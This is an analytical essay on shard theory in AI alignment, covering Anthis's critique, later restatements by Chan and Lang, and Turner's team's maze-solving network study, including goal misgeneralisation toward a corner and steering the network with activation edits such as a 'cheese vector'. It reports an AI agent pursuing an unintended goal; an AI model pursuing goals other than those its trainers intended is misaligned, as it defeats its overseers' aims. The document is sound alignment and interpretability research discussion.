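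Someone could run that experiment. Turner later restricted the argument to model-free methods, which would exclude EfficientZero, but this only shows that the argument was about what certain algorithms do. Anthis was right that Turner and Christiano needed clearer terms, but they needed them to state a factual disagreement they already had.

### Whether "shard" adds anything to "value"

Anthis also suspected that the idea of a shard was less central than the name implied. The posts on reward and the genome don't use the word, and Anthis thought the main essay would lose very little if "value", in its dictionary sense, replaced "shard". Anthis suggested that "Brain-Inspired Alignment" might be a clearer label until a central concept emerged.

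The essay's donut example is a reason to keep the word. A person who feels an urge to eat a nearby donut may not have a donut-shard, since the urge could come from a shard for pleasure in general or from one for fitting in with friends who are all eating donuts. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the friends leave, an urge that came from the wish to fit in should fade, while a donut-shard should still respond to the donut.

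We can express much of this in ordinary language by saying that the person values fitting in, but that leaves out the history. Pope and Turner group the parts of a shard by the past reinforcement they grew from, and those parts need not have the same goal. In their example, one part of a family-shard steers towards a happy family and another towards making one's mother proud. We normally name a value after its object, so "value" would suggest more unity than they intended. The word could also mislead because, as a reader pointed out, a person can believe that something is good without being moved to pursue it, so philosophers would call these influences "desires".

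It is less clear whether the extra content is useful. One reader compared shard theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which has a part that learns to estimate how good a position is. Neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts, so the reader asked what "shards" predicted that "the brain has a learned value network" didn't. Another asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move between shards. Pope and Turner had no such figures. Their distinction between shards and values is real, but in 2022 nobody could use it to identify a shard in a brain.

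The proposed new name, "Brain-Inspired Alignment", suits the study of human values but not Turner's argument about reward, which doesn't depend on the brain. It would also cover the work of Steven Byrnes. Shard theory had inherited an enormous amount from him, as its proponents readily acknowledged.

If shard theory was mainly a language, it should be judged by whether it helped people think and find one another's work. A later LessWrong reviewer of the main essay was doubtful. The reviewer thought most of its claims were at least approximately true, and credited its catchy terms with getting people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. But the reviewer thought almost none of the true claims were original, and found that the new ones seemed confused. The vocabulary didn't match that of existing research, which made it harder for alignment researchers to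 find that research and for outsiders to contribute. The reviewer added that people on the forum get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the old one.

The comments under the essay support part of this complaint. One reader recognised the "options" of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which are learned routines that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. Another saw a resemblance to the economist Douglas Bernheim's view that people construct their preferences when they have to make a choice. These readers could connect the new terms to older ones, but they had to work out the connections themselves. Rubin's and Pearl's notations were worth learning because they made it possible to derive results, and shard theory's vocabulary had not yet done that.

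### Turner's concession

Turner partly agreed with Anthis. He replied that he and Pope had chosen the word "shard" with care, but that calling the present version a theory "may have been a mistake", in part for Anthis's reasons. They had not reached the stage of precise predictions, though Turner thought shard theory already made some informal ones, such as that an agent trained to solve mazes would learn several context-dependent tendencies instead of a single goal.

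This concedes less than Anthis had asked for. A language makes no predictions, even informal ones, so Turner was in effect describing a theory that he and Pope had not yet stated precisely. His example is also easier to test than human behaviour. Nobody can record everything that has rewarded a person, so almost any behaviour can be explained by supposing a suitable history of rewards. With an artificial agent, researchers can choose the rewards, record the training and then change the maze to see what the agent does.

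## Later attempts to state the theory and test Turner's maze prediction

Within two months of Anthis's post, two other researchers had written out shard theory's claims one by one. Lawrence Chan, who was not part of the programme, published a list of nine in December 2022 and said its motivation was similar to that of Anthis's post. He stated actual claims where Anthis had used placeholder letters, gave his reservations about each, and suggested some experiments.

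Chan also compared shard theory with rival models of an agent. Economists often model an agent as maximising a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. Some alignment researchers divide the agent into subagents that each maximise their own score. Shards need not maximise anything, and many are inactive most of the time, so shard theory is less restrictive than its rivals in this respect. But it requires every shard to have formed through past reinforcement, which subagent models do not.

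Some of the nine claims are risky. One is that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes but relatively little on its network's architecture. Another is that trainers could learn to choose rewards that reliably produce the values they want. Chan was unsure about architecture and expected choosing the rewards to be very difficult in practice. The evidence came from small networks trained to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock. One type of network used three to five wave frequencies and another used up to fifty. Networks of the same type also settled on different frequencies when only their random starting points differed. Clock arithmetic is very different from values, but similar experiments on agents could count against these claims, and Anthis had asked for a theory that evidence could count against.

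Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, separated the claims that need the idea of a shard from those that don't. The second group includes Turner's argument about reward and the claim that people learn most of their values during their lives. This supports Anthis's suspicion that the shard was less central than the name implied.

Lang mostly accepted the definition of a shard but found it hard to draw predictions from it. Suppose an agent does something useless just before a rewarded act, and credit assignment strengthens both. Lang took a shard to contain only computations that were useful for reaching reward, so the computation behind the useless act belongs to no shard. A trained agent then contains both shards and other things, and it is unclear what observation that description would rule out. Lang cited Turner's concession about the name and concluded that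 shard theory was a frame that might help people make better predictions.

One of the claims Lang listed is more definite. Each shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities. In symbols,

π(a | s) = exp(Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(Σᵢ ℓᵢ(b, s))

Here ℓᵢ(a, s) is what shard i adds to the score of action a in situation s, and it is close to zero outside that shard's context. The sum over b covers all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. Lang didn't know whether trained networks work like this and recommended looking inside them. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), which Lang cites for this picture, noted that almost no one had studied the internal workings of reasonably large policy networks.

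A reader later told Turner it was a bad sign that someone outside the team, Chan, had written the clearest and most precise summary of shard theory. The reader argued that nobody could tell whether shard theory contradicted other views while words like "motivation" were undefined. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and said this was why he had started a project on a maze-solving network. He also argued that informal intuitions can still produce a prediction that people can judge right or wrong.

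### The prediction

Turner had made such a prediction in the comments on Anthis's post. He imagined an agent that starts on the left of a maze and has to reach a red exit placed at random in the right half. He expected training to produce one component that raises the scores of moves to the right and another that does the same for moves towards red things. In a new maze, the agent would competently go right if nothing was red, or go to a red square if one was visible. Turner contrasted this with an agent that searches for the exit because it has a single goal that is active in every context.

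For example, suppose the agent is at a fork where it can go right or up, and the "go right" component adds 2 to the score for going right. With nothing red in view, the agent goes right with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88 per cent. If a red square then appears above the agent and the other component adds 3 to the score for going up, the agent goes up with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73 per cent.

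We could write almost any pattern of behaviour as a sum like this. The prediction is testable because it implies that the components are separable, so researchers should be able to remove the pull towards red things and leave the pull to the right intact.

### A mouse, some cheese and the top-right corner

In early 2023 Turner's team studied a network with a very similar training history. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it chooses each move based on a single image of the whole maze. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

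The team then put the cheese elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a point they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes and went towards the corner in many of the others.

If the choice were random, features of the maze wouldn't help to predict it. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always guessing that it would get the cheese was correct in 71.4 per cent. The mouse was less likely to get cheese that was further from the top-right corner, more steps from the decision square, or further from the decision square in a straight line.

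The effect of straight-line distance interested the team most. If the mouse acted only to get reward soon, its behavior should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on the straight-line distance. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began. Shard theory reasoning had led the team to expect it, according to their March 2023 LessWrong post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

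But this is also the least secure of the three findings. Distances in a maze are strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks, including the main one, that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The straight-line distance had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

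The last of the four factors in the March post was the distance from the decision square to the corner. The team had also expected a mouse far from the corner to be less interested in cheese, because its situation would be less like those in which it had earned reward, but the analysis gave the opposite result. A commenter warned that correlated factors can produce misleading signs, and after further checks the team concluded that this one was a statistical artefact. They may well be right, but the theory didn't help them determine whether the effect was real.

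The post also corrects a mistake the team had only recently noticed. They had expected one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, so they had dismissed mazes where the mouse reached neither as exceptions. They came to think that the network's goals were richer than these two. This still contradicts the idea of a single goal, but it also means that the basic version of Turner's prediction, with one component for the direction and one for the object, was too simple.

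### Edits inside the network

To find out whether the network contained separable components, the team examined its activations, the numbers it computes to turn the image into a move. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved around the grid when the cheese moved around the maze.

To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mainly, though not only, the location of the cheese.

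The team could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked better near the usual route to the top right than far from it. Turner roughly estimated that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left 50 per cent of the time, but to the bottom right only about 14 per cent. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

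A commenter asked why the team treated such a channel as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation will turn out to consist of parts that don't look like motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. This definition is coherent, but it makes the steering result weak evidence for several goals. A mouse whose only goal was to get the cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its belief about where the cheese was.

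A second kind of edit comes closer to Turner's prediction. The team ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They called v the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the activations at every later step. When the mouse is on its starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. That match isn't guaranteed elsewhere in the maze, but the mouse still mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Random changes of a similar size made its behaviour incoherent.

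The team made a second vector for the top-right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. They also applied both edits at once, and each kept its effect in the maze they show. This is roughly what one would expect if the network contains separate influences.

The opposite edits failed, however. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the cheese vector probably stops the network from seeing cheese at that location, although in a few mazes the mouse didn't behave as it does when there is no cheese. If so, the edit didn't change the network's goal of reaching cheese.

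### What people expected beforehand

Some of this behaviour was known before Turner replied to Anthis. Langosco and colleagues had described goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, and one of their examples was a mouse that runs to the corner. Mini and colleagues chose this network because it misgeneralised, and Chan had also suggested looking for shards in Langosco's agents. The experiment was therefore a better test of what determines the mouse's choice, and of whether the influences on it can be separated, than of whether a maze agent would pursue something other than the cheese, which was already known.

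In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner asked readers to forecast the results shortly before he published them, and promised to share them whether or not they confirmed his hunches. One forecaster put a 65 per cent chance on the team concluding that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one, and said this was what "must obviously be going on". The same person expected straight-line distance from the cheese to matter, but not distance through the maze. Another put 0.5 per cent on a single goal and 99 per cent on something weirder than either that or several contextual goals.

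These forecasts make the results less distinctive. The first forecaster had heard a little about the findings, so the forecast may not have been entirely independent, but it was based mainly on the network being convolutional. Each layer of such a network combines information only from neighbouring parts of the image and applies the same operation everywhere. This kind of network may most easily learn "go to the cheese when it is close". Straight-line distance could then matter because of the architecture, regardless of the reward history. Training a different kind of network on the same mazes would help to separate these explanations.

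Architecture doesn't so easily explain why the mouse is more attracted to cheese when the cheese is near the corner. This was the strongest of the three factors, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. In one maze the mouse detours four squares for cheese, while in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. Shard theory explains this well, because the corner is where the mouse was rewarded for seeking cheese. But anyone who expects networks to behave most reliably on inputs that resemble their training would have predicted it too.

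### Shard theory against the plainer explanation

Turner argued that the result did refute one rival view. He wrote that if training selected above all for goals that maximise reward, this network should always go to the cheese, because reaching the corner block earns nothing unless the mouse finds the cheese there. A commenter doubted that anyone held so extreme a view. The mouse also got the cheese reliably during training, so a policy of going to the corner and then looking for cheese nearby already earned the reward. The experiment shows that such a policy can fail to get the cheese in new mazes, which researchers who study goal misgeneralisation would have expected.

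Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese always in one of the two smallest regions, either the top-right square or the top-right two-by-two block. These networks didn't pursue cheese outside the corner area at all. Training on mazes therefore doesn't automatically produce several goals. They appeared when the cheese's position varied enough to make the corner alone a poor guide. A theory of how values form should be able to predict how much variation this takes, but shard theory didn't predict it.

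A later critic argued that the good parts of shard theory basically explain policy-gradient reinforcement learning to people who work on AI safety, though the critic gave it credit for that. Turner answered a similar doubt by saying that shard theory had led him to try the project and its edits. He found it very helpful throughout, although he hadn't yet carefully worked out how much of the success to attribute to it. This is a good reason for him to keep using the theory, but it gives other people little reason to prefer it to the simpler claim that networks learn different responses for different contexts.

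A bet discussed under the team's follow-up analysis would have been a sharper test. A sceptic thought the mouse's odd habits mattered only because it often missed the cheese, and predicted that slightly better training would produce a pure cheese-finder. A respondent predicted that many slight changes to the training would not. The sceptic then offered even odds that DreamerV3, a stronger system that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time after the same training. The respondent would have been somewhat surprised by that result. Anthis had found this kind of claim missing, one where the two sides disagree about a number before anyone has measured it.

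### Why Turner stopped writing about the theory

Turner later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew the theory, or that they had invented it themselves, though they didn't seem to him to understand it. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. Developing the theory further seemed less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards.

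In an October 2024 retrospective on his research page, Turner added that AI was moving quickly and that he wanted to have a concrete effect. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet wasn't very productive. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't and let them ask how he had done it.

The cheese vector gave Turner something like this. His team soon applied the same method to the language model GPT-2-XL by adding the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Other researchers had already extracted such "steering vectors" from language models, but Turner helped popularize them. But their success doesn't confirm shard theory, because the method requires only that the difference between two sets of activations captures something useful.

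Turner still thought in 2024 that shard theory was broadly correct. He wished he had set out its claims as a list of propositions, which would have been easier to criticise, and had called it the "shard frame". Anthis had also preferred "frame" to "theory". Turner thought shard theory fit chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be.

Turner still believed that a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on one. *Team Shard*, his group's page at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, lists making shard theory more mathematically rigorous among the projects he would like to support.

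In March 2026 LessWrong users were discussing what to think of shard theory now that many AI agents write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they act. Such an agent can write down a goal and return to it many steps later, in a quite different context. The maze network couldn't do this because it had no memory and chose each move from one image.
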